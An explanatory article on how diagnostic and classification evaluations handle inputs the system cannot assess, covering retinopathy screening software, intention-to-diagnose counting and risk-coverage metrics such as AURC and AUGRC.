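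No algorithm for defining the applicability domain has general support, and developers set the thresholds themselves. In AmesNet's main test set, raising the similarity threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 would cut coverage, the share of chemicals inside the domain, from 49% to 22%. There is no chemical basis for calling either threshold correct. Plotting the error rate against coverage would show the effect of every threshold at once. In the challenges, however, the organizers scored each tool only at the coverage its developers had chosen, except for TIMES_AMES, which they scored at two levels.

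Restricting a model to its applicability domain also discards correct predictions. In Phase II, TIMES_AMES correctly classified 76% of the chemicals outside its domain. About 210 of the roughly 265 mutagens it identified were outside the domain, so a user who ignored every out-of-domain result would have missed those warnings. One way to keep them is to act on positive predictions both inside and outside the domain, but rely on negative ones only inside it. ICH M7 comes close to this, since it treats a positive from either model as a sign of risk and sends out-of-domain results to an expert.

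How widely developers define their domains may depend on who bears the consequences of leaving chemicals out. The challenges did not penalize missing predictions, so a vendor could raise its scores by making predictions only for the easy chemicals. In drug approval, the company needs an expert review for every chemical without a prediction, which gives it a reason to prefer tools that produce a prediction for every chemical.

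## Diabetic retinopathy screening and the images nobody could grade

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness after years without symptoms, so health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A trained grader looks for signs such as small bleeds and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. By 2017–18 England's programme was screening 2.2 million people a year, with up to three people grading each patient's photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Grading software could take over much of that work, or let clinics without a specialist offer screening.

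Some photographs are too blurred, dark or obstructed to grade. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) lists dirty camera lenses, small pupils, cataract (a clouding of the eye's lens) and other retinal diseases among the causes. Drops that widen the pupil help, but clinics outside hospitals often don't use them. An evaluator who leaves the ungradable photographs out of a test is using image quality as an exclusion rule. Anyone can apply this rule to a new patient, because it requires only the photograph. But several of the causes are eye diseases, so the excluded patients may be sicker than the rest.

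### Counting results that nobody can read

Researchers usually summarize a diagnostic test in a 2×2 table, with columns for people with and without the disease and rows for positive and negative results. An unreadable result fits neither row, so a 3×2 table adds a third, which shows how many results were unreadable and how many of those patients had the disease. *Fibroadenoma of the breast in a South African population*, a study of needle biopsies and ultrasound scans, credits the method to Simel and colleagues.

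The table leaves open how to score the third row. In an "intention to diagnose" analysis, researchers count every unreadable result as an error. It becomes a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. Let u₁ be the share of people with the disease whose result is unreadable, and u₀ the same share among people without it. Then

sensitivity over all patients = sensitivity on readable results × (1 − u₁)

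specificity over all patients = specificity on readable results × (1 − u₀)

A test might detect 90% of cases when its results are readable, but give unreadable results for 10% of the people with the disease. If those people are counted as missed cases, its sensitivity is 81%.

*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a medical thesis based on a 2012 BMJ paper, compared the two ways of counting for CT angiography of the heart, a scan that looks for narrowed coronary arteries. The reference standard was conventional angiography, which requires a catheter. Schütz found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients, but only 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, allowed both calculations. The table gives his results, except for specificity, which comes from a later analysis of the same 26 studies, *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies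 accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014).

| Measure | Unreadable scans left out | Unreadable scans counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a doctor should multiply the odds of disease after seeing a positive or negative result.

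Counting unreadable scans as errors raises the share of diseased patients missed from 1.8% to 7.3%. By the formulas above, the drops in sensitivity and specificity imply that roughly 6% of patients with narrowed arteries and 13% of those without had unreadable scans.

Ma and colleagues object that the lower figures are too low. Leaving out unreadable results gives the right sensitivity if the scan would have detected the disease equally often in affected people with and without readable results. It gives the right specificity if the scan would likewise have cleared unaffected people equally often. This is true even if unreadable results are more common in one group than in the other. Ma and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. When 10% of results in each group were unreadable, intention to diagnose underestimated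 both figures by about 12% of their true value, while leaving the unreadable results out gave almost the right answer.

But they built that assumption into every scenario they simulated, so the simulations can't show whether it holds for real scans. We have some reason to doubt it for heart scans. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, note that unreadable results are especially common where calcium has built up in the arteries, and a reader forced to interpret those stretches would probably make more mistakes. They advise against dropping indeterminate results and recommend the 3×2 table with the intention-to-diagnose count.

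The two counts also suit different decisions. For a patient with an even chance of narrowed arteries, a negative scan leaves a 2% chance of disease by the first column and 8% by the second. If the assumption holds, the 2% is the better guide for a doctor who already has a readable scan. A doctor deciding whether to order the scan doesn't yet know whether it will be readable, so the lower sensitivity of 92.7% is more relevant.

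Other researchers have since adopted the stricter count. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis, uses it as a worst case. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) counts ChatGPT's inconclusive answers about 300 growths in or near the ovaries as misclassifications.

### A Danish study in which the software rejected nothing

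Both ways of counting require someone to notice that a result is unreadable. Krogh and colleagues tested RetinaLyze, a commercial screening program, in ten Danish general practices in 2022 and 2023. Practice staff photographed the eyes of people with type 2 diabetes without widening their pupils, and the program checked the photographs for red spots typical of retinopathy. It shows green for no changes, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey if the photograph is too poor to analyse. About six weeks later, on average, the patients went to an eye clinic, where staff widened their pupils and took new photographs. Two retina specialists graded these without knowing the software's results. Of the 220 patients, 183 attended both appointments.

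The software never showed grey for any of the practice photographs, but two experienced quality controllers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. The percentage fits a total of 366 photographs, two for each patient. A photograph counted as ungradable if either controller rejected it, and their published rate of agreement (89.2%) implies that both rejected only about 28. Some of the 68 were therefore borderline, but the software also didn't flag the ones that both controllers rejected.

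The accuracy analysis covers 336 photographs, including 62 of the ungradable ones. Krogh and colleagues published one table for all 336 and another for the 274 gradable ones. Subtracting the second table from the first gives the software's results on the 62 ungradable photographs.

| Photograph and software result | Retinopathy | No retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable, software positive | 12 | 29 |
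| Gradable, software negative | 3 | 230 |
| Ungradable, software positive | 2 | 2 |
| Ungradable, software negative | 2 | 56 |
| Total | 19 | 317 |

The software marked 58 of the 62 ungradable photographs as clear, including two of the four from eyes with retinopathy. Its error rate was 6.5% on these photographs, compared with 11.7% on the gradable ones. The rate was probably lower because nearly all of the eyes were healthy and blurred photographs show fewer red spots that could trigger false alarms. An evaluator who looked only at the error rate would conclude that the software works better on ungradable photographs than on gradable ones.

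The same data give very different scores depending on how the evaluator treats the 62 photographs.

| Treatment of the 62 ungradable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the software's answer | 14 of 19 (73.7%) | 286 of 317 (90.2%) |
| Leave them out | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 230 of 259 (88.8%) |
| Count them as errors | 12 of 19 (63.2%) | 230 of 317 (72.6%) |
| Refer all of them to a specialist | 16 of 19 (84.2%) | 230 of 317 (72.6%) |

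Krogh and colleagues report the first two rows. The approach in the fourth row, which also refers the ungradable eyes, finds the most disease, but it would refer 103 of the 336 eyes, compared with 45 for the software alone.

With only 19 diseased eyes, the study can't establish that ungradable photographs make the software miss more disease. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 51.2% to 88.2% with all photographs and from 51.9% to 95.7% without the ungradable ones. The software missed five diseased eyes. If it were equally likely to miss disease in gradable and ungradable photographs, at least two of those misses would fall among the four diseased eyes with ungradable photographs about 27% of the time. The predictive value is less reassuring than it looks, because 98.3% of the eyes that the software marked as clear were free of retinopathy, but so were 94.3% of all the eyes in the analysis.

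The quality check caught none of the 68 photographs, which is enough to show that it failed. If it could catch even 5% of such photographs, it would have had only about a 3% chance of missing all 68. The training covered judging quality by eye, but staff also heard there that the software would detect poor photographs, and a few relied on the software alone. The camera showed each photograph for only two seconds unless staff reopened it.

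Krogh and colleagues also excluded people over 70 before taking any photographs, partly because older patients are harder to photograph. The patients with ungradable photographs were indeed older than average. The researchers also dropped eyes on which the two specialists disagreed about whether retinopathy was present, which they acknowledge may have made the software look more accurate. RetinaLyze has been on sale since 2013 and detects only red spots, so the results are little guide to the accuracy of newer deep-learning systems.

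### How much a poor photograph matters

Li, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning from "passive feeding" to "selective eating" of real-world data*, had enough diseased eyes to measure the effect of image quality. They used ultra-widefield photographs, which show much more of the retina than ordinary ones do. They called a photograph poor if more than a third of the retina was obscured, or if a grader couldn't make out the blood vessels around the optic disc or in the macula, the central part of the retina. They ran three existing disease detectors on good and poor photographs from two Chinese hospitals.

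The largest drop was in a detector for lattice degeneration, a thinning at the edge of the retina, and for breaks in the retina. Neither is a form of diabetic retinopathy. These are its results at Xudong Ophthalmic Hospital:

| | Good photographs | Poor photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,643 | 317 | 2,960 |
| Number with the disease | 156 | 45 | 201 |
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.947 |
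| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 53.3% | 86.6% |
| Specificity | 97.6% | 67.3% | 94.6% |

The detector's AUC of 0.635 on the poor photographs isn't far above guessing. The overall AUC of 0.947 still looks respectable because only 11% of the photographs were poor. But those photographs contained 22% of the diseased eyes, and the percentages imply that the detector missed about 21 of them, compared with about six in the good photographs. A quality filter would therefore remove nearly four-fifths of the missed disease from the data.

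The other two detectors look for damage from glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, and for deposits in the retina. Their AUCs fell less, from 0.967–0.995 on good photographs to 0.779–0.853 on poor ones.

This is evidence against applying Ma and colleagues' assumption to eye screening. The assumption allows disease to be more common among patients with unreadable photographs, as it was here for all three detectors. But it also requires the method to do equally well on their eyes, and all three did much worse. The assumption could still hold for the question of how well the detectors would have done on those eyes with good photographs.

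### The patients whose photographs drop out

*Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) compared screening software with first-year resident doctors at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The residents examined 435 new patients in person, and the software analysed photographs of the same patients' eyes. One task was to identify possible glaucoma from the cup-to-disc ratio, which measures how much of the optic disc its central hollow takes up. The reference standard was the average of three ophthalmologists' measurements from the photographs.

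The ophthalmologists could provide a reference value for 78.6% of the patients, the software gave a measurement for 61.6%, and the residents recorded one for 95.4%. Only 245 patients (56.3%) had all three. Among these, the software classified 88.6% correctly and the residents 82.9%. The comparison therefore covers only patients the software could assess, although the residents had assessed nearly everyone.

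Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues also looked at what the residents had diagnosed in patients without a reference value. They list the diagnoses that were at least a quarter more common in that group, including these:

| Residents' diagnosis | Patients with a reference value | Patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal detachment | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Vitreous hemorrhage (bleeding into the gel that fills the eye) | 1.5% | 7.5% |
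| Pathological myopia (severe short sight with retinal damage) | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Cataract | 7.2% | 9.2% |

Retinal detachment was about eight times as common among the excluded patients as among those who remained, while the difference for cataract was small. The exclusions were clearly not random, and they removed some of the patients who most needed treatment.

They also affected the study's most striking result. The software detected every case of retinal disease with a high risk of vision loss among the 395 patients whose photographs it could analyse, while the residents detected 80.5%. The definition of high risk includes retinal detachment and vitreous hemorrhage. The residents diagnosed one or the other in 15.4% of the patients whose photographs were too poor for the software, or about six people, none of whom counted as a miss for the software. In use, the software still flags some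 patients without usable photographs. For example, it reports a possible clouding of the eye if such a patient is at least 60 and has blurry vision.

The team then switched off the software's quality check for the glaucoma task, which raised the share of patients with a measurement from 61.6% to 96.8%. Among patients with a reference value, the software correctly classified 86.5% of those whose photographs had passed the check and 76.7% of those whose photographs had failed. Sensitivity was almost the same in the two groups, and the lower accuracy came from more false alarms. In the Danish study, poor photographs had led to fewer false alarms, so an evaluator can't assume that poor photographs will change the false alarm rate in a particular direction.

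### From the first approval to everyday clinics

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reviewing the images. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, reports the results of its main trial, which enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%. It could analyse the images of 96.1% of the participants who had a complete reference examination. If unreadable images were equally common among people with and without retinopathy, counting them as errors would lower the sensitivity to about 83.8%. The trial's protocol allowed staff to take new photographs and widen a patient's pupils when the first attempt failed, which helps explain why so few people had unreadable images.

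*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in Thailand used Google's software in ordinary clinics, many of which had no room that they could darken. In the first six months the software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Rejecting a doubtful photograph is safer than guessing, but nurses had to tell those patients to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see no disease in the photographs that the software had rejected.

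Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, without filtering the images for quality. HealthDay (2021) reported that sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Of the patients whom an algorithm cleared, between 6% and 17% needed a referral according to the reference grades. The veterans may also have differed in other ways from the people in the companies' own tests, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to image quality. But the spread shows that a buyer could infer little about an algorithm's performance from its approval or its vendor's published scores.

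The systems have changed since these three studies, but newer results from clinics don't suggest that poor photographs have become rare. The Danish controllers rejected 18.6% of photographs in 2022–23. In Mexico City in 2024, the software rated images inadequate for 9.2% of patients when checking for retinal disease and for 38.4% when measuring the optic disc. Some of these figures count photographs and others count patients, and the cameras and standards differ, so they don't form a trend. But they show that the share of ungradable images depends on the clinic and the task as much as on the software, so a buyer can't assume that the share from another site's trial will apply.

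### Why evaluators leave the images out, and what happens if they don't

*Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (Uy, Fielding and colleagues, 2023) combined 15 studies that had tested software on newly screened patients. "Referable" means moderate retinopathy or worse, or swelling of the macula, although some studies left swelling out of their definition. Across 45,785 patients, pooled sensitivity was 95.3% and specificity was 92.0%. Uy and colleagues excluded ungradable images from the calculation because including them might make the assessment inaccurate and its results hard to interpret.

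Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues give a more specific reason, that nobody can mark the software's answer on a photograph the experts couldn't grade. This is true if the experts have only the photograph, but another examination of the patient can provide the reference standard. Krogh and colleagues knew which of the ungradable eyes had retinopathy because specialists had graded new photographs taken through widened pupils. In Mexico City, the residents could diagnose a detached retina in person even when the photograph was useless. A second examination costs money, and some patients won't attend (37 of the 220 in Denmark didn't). But an evaluator could offer it only to patients with ungradable photographs and still learn most of what is missing.

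Evaluators can also avoid the problem by scoring the decision about the patient rather than the diagnosis. A patient whose retina nobody can see should go to a specialist whatever the diagnosis, so the correct decision is known. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, did this in Dominica, where a mobile clinic photographed 587 people with a smartphone-based camera. They defined a patient as referable if the clinic's trained grader found moderate or worse retinopathy or swelling of the macula, or could not grade one of the eyes.

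By this definition, 267 patients needed a referral, and the software identified 207 of them, a sensitivity of 77.5%. For 52 of the 267, the grader could grade neither eye. Without them, sensitivity was 175 of 215, or 81.4%, so the software must have given 20 of the 52 a negative result. If the clinic had referred all 52 automatically, it would have found 227 of the 267, or 85.0%. Specificity is 91.5% in every version, because this definition counts every ungradable patient as needing referral, so none can be a false alarm. An intention-to-diagnose analysis instead counts an ungradable patient as an error whether or not the patient has retinopathy.

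Kemp and colleagues think the figure without the 52 patients is probably the better measure of the algorithm, since in normal use the software prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph. They ran the software only after the screening had ended, so that it couldn't influence the grader, and this disabled the prompt. They say a measure of the whole programme has to count the ungradable patients, because an ophthalmologist will need to examine them and may find a cataract or a damaged cornea.

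Uy and colleagues also recommend referring patients whose images the software can't grade, but their workload estimate leaves those patients out. Among 1,000 people of whom 6.5% have referable retinopathy, they calculate that the software would correctly refer 62, miss three and refer 75 unnecessarily, making 137 referrals. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 have ungradable photographs and are no more likely than the others to have retinopathy. The software would refer about 123 of the remaining 900, and adding the 100 ungradable patients would bring the total to about 223. A country that adopts screening software because it has few specialists might not be able to see the extra patients. Uy and colleagues cite UK guidance that technical failures should not exceed 5% of screenings, and the rate in the Danish practices was several times that limit.

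Retaking the photograph is cheaper than a referral when the fault lies with the camera or the operator. In *DeepMonitoring*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a program that rejects poor smartphone photographs of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and identifies what is wrong with them. An operator told that a photograph is out of focus or too dark can correct the problem on the spot. But a retake won't give a clear view through a dense cataract, so some patients will always need an examination.

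A clinic has to recognize a poor photograph before retaking it or referring the patient. Li, Guo and colleagues' filter caught 96.6% of the poor photographs at Xudong and wrongly rejected 1.2% of the good ones. At those rates, about 11 of the 317 poor photographs would still reach the disease detector, and about 32 good ones would lead to an unnecessary retake or referral. RetinaLyze's check caught none of the 68 photographs that the Danish controllers rejected. If a practice had relied on that check, those patients would still have received results, and most of the results would have been green.

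## Image classifiers that may decline to answer

The Danish eye screening software relied on a separate quality check to catch photographs it couldn't handle. Many image classifiers instead abstain when their own confidence in an answer falls below a threshold, which researchers call selective prediction. The most common confidence score comes from the softmax, a final calculation that gives each possible answer a share of 1. The largest share is the confidence. With a threshold of 0.90, the system answers when a photograph gets 0.97 for "cat" but sends one that gets 0.62 to a person or a slower model.

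C. K. Chow proposed a reject option for character recognition in 1957 and later described the trade-off between errors and rejections. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out a general theory in 2010, including the risk–coverage curve. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) traces the idea from there to a 2017 method that sets a deep network's rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee on its error rate.

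The system can apply a confidence threshold to any new input, but some wrong answers have high confidence, and those become silent failures.

### Drawing a risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, an evaluator ranks the test predictions from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. Let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction in place i is wrong and 0 if it is right. After accepting the first k of N predictions, the coverage is k/N, and there are two ways to express the errors:

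selective risk = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k

generalized risk = (e₁ + … + eₖ)/N

Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, which equals coverage times selective risk. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets the fifth and ninth wrong. The last two columns of the table show the effect of moving the error in fifth place to first and the four correct predictions above it down one place each.

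| Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk | Selective risk after the move | Generalized risk after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 10% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 10% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |
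| 90% | 22.2% | 20% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Plotting either risk against coverage gives a curve. Selective risk can fall as coverage rises, because each extra correct answer lowers the share of answers that are wrong, but generalized risk can only rise or stay level. A perfect confidence score would rank both errors last, so the classifier would make no mistakes until coverage passed 80%.

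### AURC and AUGRC

Researchers who compare many confidence scores usually reduce each curve to one number. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed averaging generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC):

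AURC = (1/N)·Σₖ (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k

AUGRC = (1/N)·Σₖ (e₁ + … + eₖ)/N

Lower is better for both. AUGRC is the share of all inputs that become silent failures, averaged over the possible thresholds.

Moving the one error in the example raises AURC from 0.106 to 0.314 and AUGRC from 0.08 to 0.12. But the two orderings have the same selective risk at 50% coverage or more. A clinic that needs answers for 80% of its images would therefore get the same selective risk from either ordering, although one has about three times the AURC.

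AURC rises so much because selective risk divides errors by the number of accepted predictions, which is small at low coverage. If the first accepted prediction is wrong, the error rate at that point is 100%. In a ranking of ten predictions, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.100 to AURC, while moving one from tenth to ninth adds 0.011. Either move adds 0.01 to AUGRC.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight of each error in AURC. If G is the share of inputs with confidence no higher than the error's, the weight in a very large population is −ln(1 − G), which averages 1 over all inputs. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the edge of the most confident 1% has a weight of 4.6. In a test set of 10,000 images, their formula for finite samples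 gives the most confident prediction a weight of 9.8, nearly ten times the average. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is G, so an error at the very top has about twice the average weight.

AURC can therefore give a better score to a worse system. Suppose another classifier gets the third, fourth and seventh of its ten predictions wrong. It makes more errors than the reordered classifier, which gets the first and ninth wrong, and it is also worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Yet its AURC is lower, and therefore better, at 0.300 compared with 0.314 for the reordered classifier. Its AUGRC is worse, at 0.19 compared with 0.12.

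Traub and colleagues compared two confidence scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One came from Deep Gamblers, which trains a network to hold back on uncertain images, and the other from repeated runs of a network with random parts switched off (dropout). Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse because a few of its 446 errors were very confident. The images behind both methods' most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly have measured labelling mistakes.

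A user who plans to accept only the most confident tenth of predictions needs the selective risk at 10% coverage. AURC is a poor substitute because it averages over every coverage level. One could argue for AURC that confident errors, which matter to this user, are the most dangerous because only a very strict threshold would stop them, but the user would still need the risk at 10% coverage. Traub and colleagues also keep selective risk to report on a chosen threshold, because it gives the chance of error for a patient whose image the system has already accepted.

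For large test sets, AUGRC also depends on just two quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − q)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the classifier's accuracy without abstention, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking makes q equal to 1 and leaves only the second term. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reports an accuracy of 94.35% and a q of 93.7% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with softmax confidence. The resulting AUGRC is about 0.005, or five silent failures per 1,000 images. A perfect ranking would still leave 0.0016, so better confidence scores could remove about two-thirds of the total. Removing the rest would require a more accurate classifier.

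### What changed when Traub and colleagues re-ranked the scores

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, including house numbers, wildlife photographs and tissue slides. Switching the ranking metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six datasets. They repeated the comparison on 500 random resamples of each test set, and each metric gave a stable ranking, so chance differences between test images are unlikely to explain the changes.

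Changing the metric moved some scores several places in the ranking, even with the same trained models. The Deep Gamblers score rose from eighth to third on CIFAR-10, and one dropout score fell from fifth to ninth on BREEDS, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. But a large change in rank can reflect a small difference in performance. On BREEDS, the scores in fourth to ninth place had AUGRC values between 0.00686 and 0.00698, a difference of about one silent failure per 10,000 images. The choice of metric matters for claims about which method is best, but a user might not notice the difference between these six.

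Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric in 2022, and two years later some of the same researchers proposed replacing it with AUGRC. AURC is still common. Gogulapati reports it, and so does *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), which tests confidence scores on chest X-rays.

### Errors in the programs that calculate AURC

Jaeger and colleagues also found faults in two public programs for calculating AURC. Both faults involve ties, which are common because many predictions can have a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. No threshold can separate tied predictions, so the system has to accept all of them or none. But one program treated each tied prediction as a separate step, so its result depended on their arbitrary order.

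The other program had no defined endpoint for the curve at low coverage. Suppose the four most confident predictions in the reordered example all have a confidence of 1. The system must accept all four or none, so its lowest coverage above zero is 40%, where its selective risk is 25%. The program let the risk drop to zero below that point, so the range from 0% to 40% added nothing to the area. This favours methods whose lowest coverage is high, and here it would hide much of the effect of an error made with full confidence. Jaeger and colleagues' version keeps the risk at its last measured value down to zero coverage, which adds 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.10, to the AURC.

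Researchers still use different conventions for the endpoint, where the system accepts no inputs. Gogulapati leaves the error rate undefined there, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set accuracy to zero. Any convention is arbitrary, since there are no answers to mark, but two papers need to use the same one for their areas under the curve to be comparable.

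Rounding creates many of the ties. Computers usually store these scores with 32 bits, which rounds very confident softmax scores up to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of one CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions. The classifier's AURC was 0.0035 with 32 bits and 0.00095 with 64, although its accuracy was 98.8% in both cases. Papers that used 32-bit softmax scores as a baseline may have made their own methods look better by comparison.

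### When abstaining helps the average but not a minority

Every score discussed so far is an average over all inputs. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined three image datasets and two text datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading clue. They divided each dataset into groups by the right answer and whether the clue was present, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the classifier abstained more often.

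| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy in the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Decide whether a celebrity's hair is blond | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | Rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lung in an X-ray | A support device, such as a chest tube | Rises, then falls |
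| CivilComments | Identify toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| MultiNLI | Judge how two sentences are logically related | Negation words | Rises more slowly than in other groups |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

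In CelebA, the worst group tends to be blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training examples (1,387 of 162,770). The classifier was more likely to be wrong about this group when it was more confident, so a stricter threshold removed a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Because the group is so small, its losses barely affect the average. In the X-ray data, the worst group tends to be patients who have fluid around the lung but no device. Some of them may not have been diagnosed yet, and those are the patients it is most important for a screening tool to find.

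Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin, which is the confidence of a correct prediction or minus the confidence of a wrong one. They measure confidence on a scale where zero means complete uncertainty. With a threshold of τ, the system is right on inputs with margins of at least τ, wrong on those at or below −τ, and abstains in between. Suppose the margins in two groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for a large group and on −0.25 for a small one. A threshold of 1 then gives these results:

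| Group | Share of inputs | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy with the threshold | Coverage with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Small | 5% | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82% | 94% | 51% |

"Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" proves a result for margin distributions that are symmetric and meet a condition on their shape, as normal distributions do. Raising the confidence threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if that accuracy is at least 50% when the classifier answers every case, and steadily lowers it otherwise. CelebA fits this result, since its worst group starts below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and the X-ray data lost accuracy despite starting above 50%, but their margin distributions are asymmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

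Jones and colleagues chose datasets already known to contain misleading clues, and they selected the X-ray training images so that the clue matched the answer 90% of the time. The results therefore show that abstention can harm a group, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The remedy they describe is to train the classifier to minimize its loss on the worst-performing group. After this training, abstaining improved accuracy in the worst groups too, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels during training, so it can't protect unlabeled groups.

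### When the images change

A threshold chosen on one set of images may not work on another. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, to keep the error rate among accepted images to 15%. The thresholds worked on test images from the same source but began to fail when the researchers corrupted the images.

The best confidence score can also change. Traub and colleagues tested classifiers that look for cancer in tissue slides, first on slides like those in training and then on slides from a new hospital. These are some of the results:

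| Confidence score | AUGRC × 1,000, familiar slides | AUGRC × 1,000, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 8.1 | 91 |
| ConfidNet (a separate network that estimates confidence) | 4.4 | 86 |
| Deep Gamblers, its own score | 3.5 | 124 |
| Deep Gamblers, softmax with dropout | 3.5 | 149 |

The two Deep Gamblers scores were among the best four on familiar slides, but they came 11th and 13th of 13 at the new hospital. Part of the increase in every row may come from lower accuracy rather than worse ranking, since AUGRC reflects both. Deep Gamblers also changes how the classifier learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Still, the test on familiar slides would have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing a system. In Jaeger and colleagues' wider study, none of the newer published methods beat the simple softmax scores across all the kinds of change tested.

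Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks all its correct predictions above its incorrect ones. The ideal classifier makes no errors until coverage, the share of inputs it answers, reaches its overall accuracy a. At a higher coverage c, its accuracy on the inputs it answers is a/c. The gap between the real and ideal classifiers widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and also on slides from a new hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. But the gap also depends on overall accuracy, so its widening is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If confidence scores were random, the largest gap would be 5 points for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 30 points for one with 70%, a sixfold increase with no change in the quality of the ranking.

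Developers often adjust a classifier's confidence figures with temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a constant so that, for example, predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot found that, on ordinary test images, this made the confidence figures more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, because it barely alters which predictions rank highest. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap more, but requires running all five.

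Users can also check for a drop in accuracy before they rely on a threshold. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines several confidence signals to estimate whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is lower than on its test set by more than a chosen margin. On images of land use, the method detected every drop of more than 3%. But the estimate assumes that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy on the new data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the data have changed, and they recommend continuing to check quality and adjusting the margin.

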